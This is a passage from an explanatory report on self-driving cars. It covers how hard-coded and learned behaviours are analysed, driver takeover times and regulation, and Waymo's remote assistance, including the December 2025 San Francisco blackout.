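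Waymo's plan to give its cars information about power cuts doesn't settle the question either, since that information could be used in a written condition or as an input to a network. The evidence supports a written requirement that acts on learned detection, but it does not show why a car asks for help at one dark signal and drives on at the next. An investigator would need Waymo's request logs and the software version in each car to find out.

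### Looking inside the network

If the company provided the network itself, researchers could try to examine its internal workings directly. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the driving network's internal numbers into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then look for features that respond to something recognisable, such as a red light.

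Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested a research model that uses one front camera and chooses among 50 possible paths in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They changed a green light to red in images while keeping the car's past movement and intended route the same. In one example, a few of the model's internal features changed sharply, and the chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign to another scene also shortened the chosen path.

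The researchers then increased the activity of individual features by hand and measured the effect on braking. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it should make the car brake harder. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of the interventions, compared with about half if a feature's response to the light were unrelated to its effect on braking. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Some features that responded to the light therefore had little effect on braking.

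Motzkus and Bernhard went further and switched off three features that seemed to harm a model's choices. Its overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, although its score for making progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. This makes the way a company fixed a fault a less reliable sign of whether the behaviour was hard-coded or learned, because an engineer could in principle disable part of a learned behaviour without retraining, much as Tesla disabled its rolling stop. Adding the autoencoder had also lowered the model's overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the researchers were studying a slightly altered version of the network.

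These methods do not yet settle whether a behaviour in a car on the road was hard-coded or learned. Both studies used research models rather than the networks in Tesla's or Waymo's cars. Gagvani and colleagues tested their model on recorded scenes, so its choices never affected what the camera recorded next. Motzkus and Bernhard call a full understanding of such features "a largely open research problem". Even a full understanding of the network would not cover the code around it. A network might contain a clear red-light feature while a separate written rule stops the car.

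### Finding the fault, checking the fix and questioning the company

Whether a behaviour was hard-coded or learned affects where engineers look for a fault. They search the code and the car's log for a written rule, and compare software versions and training data for a network. A mixture requires both. Waymo's features for keeping out of a bus's way were older than the fault, so engineers who checked only for recent edits to those features would have missed the change in prediction.

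Whether a behaviour was hard-coded or learned also affects how testers verify a fix. Tesla could confirm that the new software had disabled the rolling stop and then test a few cars. Even with the function still in place, testers could run all 128 combinations (2⁷) of its seven yes-or-no conditions. A learned behaviour has no such list of combinations, so testers have to rely on samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those encounters must also resemble the ones on real roads. A hard-coded rule needs similar sampling if its input comes from a neural network.

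A regulator can ask for the text of a hard-coded rule, but for a learned policy it needs recordings, test results and a history of versions. NHTSA asked Waymo for both kinds of evidence in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the criteria that the car or a remote worker uses to decide whether to pass a stopped school bus, and every relevant design change since March 2020. For each incident, it requested video, the car's planned paths, its predictions of what other road users would do, and a short explanation of the decision. If these did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the software. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let investigators calculate a rate of violations.

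## Handing control to the person in the driver's seat

If someone is in the driver's seat, the software can respond to a trigger with a takeover request. This works only if the takeover time, from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering, is no longer than the time budget.

### From the alert to the first action

Suppose the car is approaching a junction with a police officer in the road, and the driver is reading a message on her phone when the alert sounds.

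| Step | What the driver has to do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Hear the tone or feel the seat vibrate | The alert is only an icon, and she is looking at her phone |
| Look up | Move her eyes to the road | She looks at the dashboard first |
| Understand the scene | Find the officer and interpret the signal | She sees a green light and misses the officer |
| Get hands and feet in place | Put the phone down, take the wheel and find the pedals | The phone slides into the footwell |
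| Decide | Choose between stopping and driving on | She assumes the car is already braking |
| Act | Brake or steer | She brakes too late, or so hard that the car behind hits her |

Drivers reach for the wheel while they are still looking around. In simulators, they typically look at the road within about a second and touch the wheel within about two, so a driver can have her hands in place before she knows what the problem is.

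Even a driver who is looking at a hazard may not realise that she has to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), 106 drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable but imperfect system. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that drivers had to understand that they needed to act, as well as see the threat.

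At the junction, the driver could likewise watch the officer, hold the wheel and wait for the car to stop. A steering-wheel sensor would detect her hands on the wheel and a camera would record that she was looking ahead, but neither would show that she expected the car to stop for the officer.

### What five or seven seconds buys

The best-known experiment on time budgets comes from Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h, told them the system was flawless, and gave them a demanding visual task. After about 14 minutes, an alert sounded as the vehicle in front changed lanes, exposing a crash that blocked the road. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had 7. A separate group drove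 the same route manually, without an alert.

| Average result | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Highest acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Highest acceleration, manual driving throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and sideways forces, so a high value means a violent manoeuvre. Drivers given 7 seconds began braking about one second later than those given 5, so they spent roughly half of the extra time deciding and had the rest for the manoeuvre. They still drove more violently than manual drivers given only 5 seconds. Few drivers in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to a second crash.

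Gold and colleagues analysed only 28 drivers who had used the automation and 13 who had not, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The gap between automated and manual driving matters more for handovers, and it appeared with both time budgets. Response speed was also a poor indicator of response quality, because the drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

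### Forty seconds to steady the car

A driver can press the brake before fully regaining control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured what happened in the minute after the automation switched off. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a motorway simulator. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive and, on another, whenever an eye tracker detected that the driver had looked away from the road for at least 10 seconds. Each time, the person drove for a minute before the automation came back on.

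Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, whichever method had switched the automation off. After the first 10 seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the automation had switched off at regular intervals. Their gaze was also steadier after these predictable switch-offs.

The 10-second condition is a hard-coded rule that acts on a measurement of the driver's gaze. By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep the automation on by facing the road, though they may not have been paying more attention to it.

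At 50 km/h, a car travels between 486 and 556 metres in 35 to 40 seconds, so a driver who took over on a city street could pass several junctions before her steering settled. The same might happen at the end of a motorway journey. A driver who takes over at the start of a 300-metre exit road and averages 60 km/h reaches the junction at the end after 18 seconds. However, the simulator had only gentle motorway curves, and steering may take a different time to settle at low speed.

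### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most takeover experiments use an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, instead asked 26 people to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers either monitored the simulated car or read a newspaper. They took considerably longer to resume control than people in published emergency experiments, and reading made their times longer and more varied.

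The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) reports that drivers travelling at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. A slow response in such a test isn't necessarily a failure, because a careful driver may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. But if engineers assume that everyone takes the average time, the car will hand control to some drivers before they are ready. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) explains that the researchers wanted designers to plan for the range of drivers.

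In an invented example, a company's cars make 1,000 takeover requests a day and give drivers enough time to respond to 95 per cent of them. Drivers will still be too slow for the other 50, and the car needs a safe response each time.

### Results from 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation depended on what the driver was doing and how urgent the situation was.

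In comparisons between conditions within the same study, a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, while a visual task without a handheld device added only 0.29 seconds. A longer time budget added 1.35 seconds, because drivers who had more time used more of it. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, which suggests that experiments with repeated requests make people look quicker than they would be after months without one.

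The researchers also built a statistical model that lets an engineer combine these effects. It starts from a driver who is doing a visual task without holding anything, hears an alert in an urgent situation and has no other traffic to consider:

```
takeover time = 2.15 s × 1.26 × 1.20 = 3.25 s

2.15 s   average for the starting case
1.26     the driver is holding a device
1.20     the driver has to take other road users into account
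```

At most junctions, the driver has to consider other road users. The 3.25 seconds is an average estimated mainly from simulator studies, and many drivers would take longer. The true average may also be higher, since studies usually left out people who never responded.

Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and because the analysis covers how quickly drivers respond but not how well. They mention earlier reviews that put the minimum higher than most takeover times would suggest. One judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

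### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) tested whether simulator times hold on real roads by comparing 26 people in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla Model S on English motorways. The requests were again unhurried, and a safety driver sat beside each person in the Tesla.

The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest responses were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds. (The simulator drivers' number, ages and range of times match those in Eriksson and Stanton's study so closely that the two papers probably share data, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

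The Tesla drivers may have taken over faster on the road because they felt in more danger, but they also had extra training and experience of driver assistance. They could take over with a stalk, a pedal or the wheel, while simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button. Both groups received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, so they knew another was coming. A driver who gets one request a month would probably be less prepared.

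Eriksson and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.97 between the simulator and road times, and took this as evidence that simulators reproduce the pattern of takeovers even if they don't reproduce the exact times. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because they first sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest, and two lists sorted this way always rise together. It shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that changing the alert or the driver's task would have the same effect in a simulator as on the road.

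Researchers can therefore reasonably use simulators to learn that a phone slows people down, but copying a time budget from one is risky. Applying the results to junctions requires a further inference, because Gold, Merat and Eriksson all tested people on motorways, where the driver mostly has to deal with traffic going the same way. At an urban junction, the driver may need to check a signal, a crossing, two side roads and a person directing traffic. These extra checks would probably lengthen takeovers, though lower speeds leave more time for them.

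### Sixty metres from a junction

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second, or 139 metres in 10 seconds. If it first detects the officer from 60 metres away and keeps its speed, it reaches her in 4.3 seconds. The table applies these figures to the driver from the model above, who is holding a phone.

| Time since the alert | What the driver has done | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Nothing yet | 60 m |
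| 1 s | Looked at the road | 46 m |
| 2 s | Put her hands on the wheel | 32 m |
| 3.25 s | Started to brake | 15 m |
| 4.3 s | | 0 m |

She has to brake at about 6.5 m/s² to stop in the last 15 metres, which is close to an emergency stop. If she takes one second longer, she has about a metre left and cannot stop in time. At 30 km/h, she would still have 33 metres when she started to brake and could stop gently, at about 1 m/s².

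A car could avoid this by making the request much earlier. At 50 km/h, it has to make the request 163 metres before the stopping point to keep its speed for 10 seconds and then, if nobody responds, brake to a stop at 4 m/s². It can do that for a mapped junction that the company has excluded from the operational design domain, but usually not for an officer who has just stepped into the road or a problem that a parked lorry hides until the last moment.

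If the car discovers the problem late, it should brake as it sounds the alert. If it brakes at 3 m/s² from 60 metres away, it stops after 4.6 seconds, with 28 metres to spare. The driver can then study the officer from a stationary car, and a slow response causes only delay. A takeover request on the approach to a junction is therefore safe only if the car can finish the approach, or stop, without the driver. These experiments do not support relying on the driver to respond quickly and well enough to brake in the last four seconds.

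### The rules in UN Regulation 157

International rules for one kind of Level 3 system already follow much of this reasoning. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods on certain roads. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*).

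The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and treats planned and unplanned events differently. The end of a motorway journey is a planned event. The car must make the request early enough to come to a standstill before that point if the driver does nothing. Roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings are unplanned, and the car must make the request when it detects them. The sequence then runs as follows:

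```
0 s            The request begins, with a visual signal and a sound
               or vibration. The system keeps driving.
By 4 s         The warning escalates and includes a vibration or
               another signal the driver can feel.
10 s or later  If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a
               minimum risk manoeuvre.
```

The car may slow down while it waits, and after a severe failure it may start the manoeuvre at once. During the manoeuvre, it puts on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². If a collision is imminent at any stage, the system must still try to avoid it. The car must also suspend any entertainment on its built-in screens when the request begins, but it can't switch off the driver's phone.

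When the driver takes the wheel in response to a takeover request, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that she is attentive, for example because she is looking mainly at the road. She can still deliberately override the system by steering or braking. The gaze check can catch a driver who grabs the wheel while still looking at her phone, but not one who looks ahead and misunderstands the junction.

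Before any request, the car also has to check that the driver is available, by looking for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it doesn't find enough of them within 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it makes a takeover request. These time limits are hard-coded, but a car may well use a trained network to recognise a blink or a closed eye. With such a network, sunglasses could make an alert driver look unavailable.

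None of this applies to an ordinary urban junction such as a four-way stop, which fails all of the regulation's conditions. The regulation covers only roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, a barrier separates the two directions of traffic, and other vehicles can't cut across the car's path.

### Level 3 cars that people could buy

Private buyers have had few Level 3 cars to choose from. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan from March 2021, with a feature for expressway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for the S-Class and the electric EQS, and later sold it in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot works in suitable motorway traffic at up to 95 km/h in Germany and 40 mph in the United States. In 2024, BMW began offering a similar feature on the 7 Series in Germany, for motorways at up to 60 km/h.

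Mercedes-Benz reduced the choice of Level 3 cars in January 2026, when it presented a revised S-Class without Drive Pilot. Much of the experience with Level 3 therefore comes from cars it had already sold. China's industry ministry, by contrast, had approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan and one from Arcfox. The approvals covered a trial on specified expressways in Chongqing and Beijing, with fleet operators rather than private owners running the cars.

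All of these features are for motorways or similar roads, and none allows the person in the driver's seat to stop watching at a four-way stop or ordinary traffic lights. Takeover requests before urban junctions are mostly still designs that companies might sell later. The closest existing case is the motorway exit.

### Control that came back too late

Two well-known cases show how little time a driver can have when a system reaches its limit. Both involved Level 2 systems, and neither is evidence about junctions specifically.

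In June 2022, NHTSA published findings on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Drivers in Gold's simulator needed about two seconds just to start braking, so Autopilot's control ended far too late for a usable handover. The finding doesn't show that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame.

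NHTSA also had detailed data from 11 of the crashes. In all 11, Tesla's system had detected hands on the wheel beforehand, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Where video was available, a driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. This resembles the test-track result, in which people held the wheel and looked at the object but didn't intervene, although the crash data can't show what the drivers were thinking.

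The other case is the crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui, China, on 29 March 2025, which killed three people. The car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway with its assisted driving system on when it reached a section where roadworks had closed its lane. According to Xiaomi, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about one second later, then steered and braked, but the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. It was still travelling at about 97 km/h shortly before the impact.

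If this timeline is accurate, the driver responded faster than the average in Zhang's meta-analysis, but at 116 km/h a car covers 64 metres in two seconds. The company's log records when the driver touched the controls, but not whether she had understood where the diversion went. A faster response might have helped a little, but an earlier warning or earlier braking would have helped far more.

### Bainbridge's argument

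The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervised industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but has less practice, because the machine does the routine work. The operator also has to monitor a system that almost never fails, and people are bad at doing that for long periods.

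Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver passes through 20 junctions a day and her car needs help at 1 in 1,000 of them. She takes over about once every 50 days. If engineers improve the car until it needs help at 1 in 10,000, she takes over less than once a year, and the junctions where it still needs help are probably the strangest ones. The improvement could still prevent many crashes, but it would make each takeover harder.

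Today's Level 3 features are a weaker case of this because drivers still handle every junction themselves once they leave the motorway. Their skills would start to fade only if the car took over most of their everyday driving. Even a skilled driver may still be unprepared when the takeover request comes. Zhang found that people are about a second faster at their second takeover, which suggests that practice with the handover also matters, though it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

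Supporters of driver monitoring reply that the car can keep people ready. A camera can detect that a driver is asleep or has been looking at her lap, and the car can warn her or stop well before it needs her. This would catch some of the worst cases, but monitoring can't restore skills she no longer practises, and the test-track drivers crashed even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road. The researchers who ran that test concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver or make sure she unmistakably understands what she has to do.

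Another option is to warn the driver earlier. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* (Pampel, Large and colleagues) compared handovers of 5 and 50 seconds in non-critical situations. At 50 km/h, a car travels 694 metres in 50 seconds. It can give that much notice before a motorway exit or a junction already identified as beyond its capabilities, but not for an officer it detects from 60 metres away. A longer warning also leads to more unnecessary requests, because more obstructions will clear between the request and the car's arrival.

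The remaining reply is to stop handing control to the driver, as Level 4 companies do. No driver is then taken by surprise, but Bainbridge's argument still partly applies, because a remote worker also receives the cases that the software couldn't resolve and hasn't driven through that junction that day. She has an advantage over the driver, though, because the car can wait safely for her answer if its engineers have designed it to. This makes the reply stronger than the other two for urban junctions, provided that stopping there doesn't create a worse danger.

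### Who is liable after a request

At Level 3, the law has to specify when responsibility for the car's behaviour returns to the person in the driver's seat. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this unusually clearly for criminal law in Great Britain.

The Act calls the person in the driver's seat a "user-in-charge" while an authorised feature is driving. The user-in-charge can't be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself, such as running a red light. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and has other duties, including insurance.

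A takeover request doesn't end her immunity immediately. The car has to give her a transition period and keep driving safely during it. The Act sets no number of seconds, but the period must be long enough for her to prepare to take control. Suppose that it lasts 10 seconds:

| Event | Position of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light 5 seconds after the request, while still driving itself | Immune from prosecution for it |
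| She takes over after 6 seconds and then runs a red light herself | Liable as the driver |
| She ignores the request, and the car commits an offence after 12 seconds | No longer immune |

The Act also requires an authorised feature to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, so the company can't abandon the car in the last of these cases. She could therefore face consequences under criminal law, and the company from the regulator, for the same event.

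Compensation works differently. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays people injured in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist doesn't first have to prove that a sensor or software was defective. If the driver took over just before the crash, lawyers might still argue about whether she or the automated system caused it.

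The British government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet applied these rules to a real takeover. When they do, they will need precise records of how the system and the driver interacted. UN Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that can establish this, including when a takeover request began and when the driver took control. With a 10-second transition period, a one-second error in those records could determine whether the driver was immune.

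## Asking a remote human for help

A robotaxi with no driver on board has to send its questions to a remote worker. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo explained how it handles these questions. Markey had written to seven companies that month about their remote assistance workers.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car comes to a lorry unloading across its lane just before a junction. The steps in this example are based on Waymo's letter.

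1. The car's software sends a request. Nobody was watching the car before this, because Waymo's agents answer requests and do not monitor vehicles.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has the right certification for it. The simplest tasks include checking whether a cabin is empty or clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The software stays in control of the car and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says it resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers.
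4. If the car still needs help, the agent studies the scene and enters an answer, such as a path around the lorry.
5. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a different car.

Waymo says the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's work. It gives no exact figure or maximum, and some waits could last several minutes even if the average is a few seconds.

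The company has published a video of the fifth step. An agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

The second step is probably hard-coded, since Waymo's systems give agents access only to the tools they are certified to use. The letter doesn't explain whether engineers wrote the check in the fifth step or trained a network to do it.

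Waymo reserves its most complex tasks for an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which deals with collisions, police officers and towing. After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The child reported minor injuries.

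### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day as the letter, that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars, although some of those cars will be charging or parked. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so each agent on duty covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

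Waymo plans its staffing using past request rates by city and time of day, and the number of trips and miles it expects. It says requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, so it does not need to add agents at the same rate as cars. This planning works as long as the cars need help at different times.

Agents have to pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. If they make a mistake, Waymo withdraws their certification at once and retrains them. Waymo measures the accuracy and speed of their answers, which can conflict because an agent who looks at the scene twice takes longer to answer. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance. Waymo gives no figure for how often its agents are wrong.

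Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a similar arrangement. Its remote workers, whom it calls tacticians, can see what the car detects and its planned actions, then assess the scene or suggest a path. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy the tacticians are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars is an important safeguard because it limits the number of requests for help.

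### Driving from a distance

Tesla's remote workers can also give advice, but they have more direct commands too, such as nudging a car a short distance forwards or backwards or restarting its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it. Tesla told Markey that a worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that the car then stays below 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that direct control can begin only from a standstill. The car must also confirm that the connection is good and its own systems are healthy.

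Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has developed a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it was out of the lane. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The tool is close to the boundary between advice and remote driving, because the human orders a specific movement but does not steer continuously.

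Delay matters more for driving because a remote driver reacts to an old picture and her command then takes time to reach the car. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad, so a picture and the command that follows it together spend about 300 or 500 milliseconds in transit. The table uses Waymo's figures as an example because Tesla gave Markey none.

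| Speed of the car | Distance covered in 300 ms | Distance covered in 500 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 4.2 m | 6.9 m |

The driver's reaction time adds to this. If she needs one second to respond, the car travels another 13.9 metres at 50 km/h but only 0.9 metres at 2 mph. Steering is also harder. If she sees the car drifting left and turns right, nothing appears to happen at first, so she may turn further and then have to correct in the other direction. Keeping the car to low speeds makes both problems much smaller.

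When a remote agent gives advice, the car still does the steering and brakes for cyclists itself. If she suggests a path around an unloading lorry, the lorry will almost certainly still be there half a second later. But some advice goes out of date quickly. "The officer is waving you through" may be wrong two seconds after she enters it. In such cases, the delay that matters is the time between the image she relied on and the car's movement, and she spends most of that time thinking.

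Five of the seven companies gave Markey latency figures, some of them in later correspondence with his staff, and the figures differ widely.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | One-way latency | Location of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada |
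| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 ms | United States |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but adds that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. It still criticises Waymo's overseas centres, partly because their latency is two-thirds higher. The difference is a tenth of a second each way, which is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to answer.

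His office also objects that Waymo's overseas agents need only a driving licence from the country where they work, and faster networks would not solve this. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. That training may be enough for agents to answer a question about an obstacle, but answering a question about who has priority depends more on knowing local law.

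### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the electricity company PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark over a large area, and police officers had to direct traffic at some junctions.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But Waymo acknowledged that the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and that late answers added to congestion. Videos showed its cars stopped in junctions with their hazard lights on.

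The evening's timeline comes from Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), which draws on text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie tells Mawakana that a Waymo car is keeping a fire engine from an active fire on Grant Avenue |
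| 6 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service |
| Before 7 p.m. | Waymo's staff clear the locations that Lurie has reported, according to Mawakana |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that those locations are clear, and then confirms that the service has stopped |

Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves so they would not all join traffic at once. Waymo resumed service a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

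*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a public hearing on 2 March 2026 cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the blackout. That is more than one long stop for every five dark signals crossed, though the comparison is rough because some cars may have stopped away from a signal or been stuck in ordinary traffic. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives a narrower count of 63 reported cases in which cars stopped inside junctions and waited for human instructions.

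SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge in requests had delayed both help for the cars and answers on the hotline. Sam Cooper, who represented Waymo at the hearing, said the company "did not perform well" that day.

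CBS News reports that the cars stopped because the mobile network failed and they lost contact with their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required them to have one. Waymo says that too many requests reached its agents, and its representatives told the hearing that the system was overwhelmed. Waymo's explanation has more support, since the delays on its hotline also suggest a shortage of staff. But both explanations could be true, because a poor connection makes each answer take longer.

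Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This is partly fair, because the cars stopped and asked for help as Waymo had intended. But engineers had designed the software to send those requests, and Waymo's remedy included updating the software with information about power cuts. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

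California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission, which issue robotaxi permits, said they were looking into the blackout. Neither appears to have published findings.

### How a queue of cars forms

A staffing level that is generous on a normal day can fail in a blackout, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 70 agents, and each answer takes 20 seconds. A car that asks for help stays where it is until it gets an answer. All these numbers are invented except the 70 agents.

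On a normal day, each car makes one request for every 30 minutes of driving. The fleet sends about 0.55 requests a second, which keeps about 11 agents busy (0.55 requests a second × 20 seconds per request). The other 59 are free, so nearly every car gets an answer within about 20 seconds.

In the blackout, cars meet dark signals constantly and each makes one request for every minute of driving. The company would need 250 agents to answer them all without a queue. Its 70 agents can finish only 3.5 requests a second (70 / 20), so the cars have to wait:

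```
T = N · S / A − D  =  1,000 · 20 / 70 − 60  ≈  226 seconds

T   time from a request to the end of the answer
N   cars on the road
S   time an agent spends on each answer
A   agents
D   driving time between one request and the next
```

The formula applies only when all the agents are busy. It works because the agents complete 3.5 requests a second for 1,000 cars, so each car gets help once every 286 seconds. The car drives for 60 of those seconds and stands still for the other 226, so about 790 of the 1,000 cars are waiting at any moment.

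The queue levels off with most of the fleet blocking the road, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Every request in this example also causes a stop of more than two minutes, and San Francisco officials counted stops of that length.

The system goes from working to blocked quite suddenly. On average, the 70 agents can keep up as long as each car drives for at least 266 seconds between requests. Below that, each second less of driving adds a second to the wait. Queues start to form slightly above 266 seconds, because requests don't arrive at an even pace.

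| Change during the blackout | Time per request | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 226 s | 790 |
| The company doubles the agents to 140 | 83 s | 580 |
| Cars ask once every five minutes of driving | 20 s | about 63 |
| The company leaves only 280 cars on the road | 20 s | 70 |

Doubling the staff would help, but more than half the cars would still be waiting. Fewer requests or fewer cars would remove the queue. Waymo first took its cars off the road and later changed the software to reduce requests. If a weak mobile signal doubled the time per answer to 40 seconds, each request would take about 511 seconds, including the wait.

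The example leaves out the way one request for help can lead to more. A car that stops in a junction blocks other cars, which may then request help with the obstruction. The example also leaves out cars that resolve their own requests, which Waymo says happens in most cases. A car can withdraw a request about a lorry once the lorry has gone. But if the car must have a human's confirmation before crossing, its request stays in the queue however high the software's confidence rises. This may be why self-resolution did not prevent the backlog in San Francisco, although Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

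### When the agent is wrong

A remote human's answer can be quick but wrong. The NTSB is investigating such a case (HWY26FH007) and published preliminary findings on 3 March 2026.

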